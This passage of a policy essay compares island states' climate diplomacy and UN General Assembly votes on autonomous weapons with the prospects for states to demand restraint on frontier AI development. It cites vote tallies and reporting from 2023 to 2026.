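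The danger from climate change has fallen somewhat. By UN estimates, projected warming this century was 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and 2.8 °C under the policies in place in 2025. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain much of the improvement, so the islands deserve only some of the credit. Even so, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

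Vanuatu later led a campaign for the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what duties states have to one another on climate change. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to prevent serious harm to the climate and may have to pay compensation if they breach it. The opinion is not binding, but campaigners and national courts can cite it. A majority of the Assembly could ask a similar question about catastrophic risks from AI, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

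### Votes on autonomous weapons

A large majority of states asks for restraint on autonomous weapons. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments endorsed the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament. They called for a binding treaty with prohibitions, and Caribbean and West African governments issued similar declarations over the next 14 months.

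The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes in December.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | India | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | Abstained |
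| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | For, or did not vote | Abstained |

The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, which also lists the United Arab Emirates among the abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded the 2024 vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States and Russia among the six opponents in 2025 and China among the abstentions. It does not list India, the Emirates, Qatar or Bahrain in either group, so they either supported the resolution or missed the vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* probably refers to the First Committee's vote in autumn 2026, but it is unclear how India and the Gulf states voted then.

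Support for a ban is weaker than these majorities suggest, because the resolutions are mild. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and encouraged existing talks in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly did not open negotiations itself, which disappointed campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution's co-sponsors included Brazil, Barbados, Sierra Leone and Vanuatu.

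Automated Decision Research, part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, found in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that 130 states had supported the general idea of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but only 76 had agreed to negotiate from the draft that experts had prepared in Geneva. Brazil spoke for 47 countries in favour of the draft, and the African members of the talks called it a sufficient foundation.

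The talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort failed and activists blamed Russia and the United States. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise that it would be binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban.

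Consensus helped island states at the Paris climate talks because the larger powers wanted an agreement and needed everyone's consent. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it helps opponents of a treaty because they are content to have no agreement. The Arms Control Association explains that the treaty's supporters turned to the General Assembly because a majority can decide there. The United States rejects global AI governance, so it would have the same advantage as the treaty's opponents in any forum on frontier AI that worked by consensus.

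By the three-step test, these states have made their demand openly but have withheld nothing, and the danger has grown during the talks. Many African armies buy drones abroad and could refuse models that choose their own targets, but there is no public sign that any has made this a condition of purchase.

### Why some states ask for restraint

One reason for the difference is that similar weapons already have victims. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) attributes the calls for a treaty to the growing use of such weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. People still steer many of those drones, and Associated Press reports that weapons able to strike independently are not yet in wide use. But a minister who has seen film of a drone attack can easily imagine one without a human operator. The heads of the UN and the Red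 Cross also made a moral argument in August, warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

However, visible victims do not always lead states to demand restraint. Bird flu had killed dozens of Indonesians, but their government demanded vaccines, because nobody was building the virus and a vaccine would protect people from it. States also sometimes demand restraint before there are any victims. No AI system has ever launched a nuclear weapon, but in December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over the command of nuclear weapons, including command systems that use AI.

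That vote is easier to explain by what each state would have to give up. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so the demand restricted only other states' weapons. France and Britain, which do have them, voted against it, although both signed the Paris Call on frontier AI a year later. India's record on autonomous weapons fits the same pattern. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed it with China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye among countries investing heavily in military AI for such weapons, and India voted against the 2023 resolution. It also resisted climate limits that would have restricted its own growth. Its more recent votes on autonomous weapons are milder. It may now worry more about these weapons, or may only have recognized that the resolutions require little.

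The island states pressed their demand for decades because their survival was threatened, but most supporters of a weapons treaty face no such threat. The states that demanded restraint all had little to give up themselves. Three cases cannot prove a rule, and a state may also build fewer weapons because it already disapproves of them. But the pattern suggests that governments find it easiest to demand restraint when other states have to exercise it.

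### Whether frontier AI has the same features

On this reasoning, states that do not build frontier AI should be demanding limits on it, but they also hope to use it. A country can give up autonomous weapons without any loss to its clinics and schools, whereas a government may expect the next general-purpose model to improve both. In this respect, frontier AI is more like coal in India than like a weapon. The resemblance would weaken if governments could rely on existing and specialised models, as the UN's scientific panel suggests. Cheap solar power has similarly made it easier for India to build fewer coal plants.

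Frontier AI also has no victims like those who moved governments to act on weapons. The break-ins of 2026 exposed computer systems but caused no disaster. An accident that killed a few hundred people might change many governments' priorities, but nobody can count on one happening before a catastrophe. The island states had decades to measure the rising sea, but an AI catastrophe might follow the first clear evidence of danger too quickly for governments to negotiate.

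If the warnings are right, an escaped superintelligence would threaten the survival of Americans and Chinese as much as everyone else's. Climate change threatens some states more than others, so Tuvalu could say that it would disappear while its larger neighbours only suffered. Because the danger from AI is shared, the states developing it have a reason of their own to be careful, which the largest polluters lacked, but there is no obvious group to lead the demand for restraint.

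Each comparison is also inexact in another way. Withholding virus samples made a pandemic more dangerous, while withholding memory chips from a reckless developer would make a catastrophe less likely. A vaccine protects whoever receives it, but a state with the best AI model could still be destroyed by someone else's. Climate change comes from billions of engines and farms, so limiting it requires almost every country to take part, whereas two governments could restrain nearly every frontier AI developer.

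Weapons treaties can also do some good without the great powers. A country that bans landmines makes its own fields safer, even if Russia keeps producing mines. States without nuclear weapons have tried the same approach, and by October 2025 the treaty prohibiting those weapons had 74 parties, none of which possessed any. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the largest nuclear powers, but its heaviest obligations fall on states that never had the weapons. A treaty on frontier AI that only non-developer states joined would cover none of the dangerous laboratories, so its members would still have to use their leverage.
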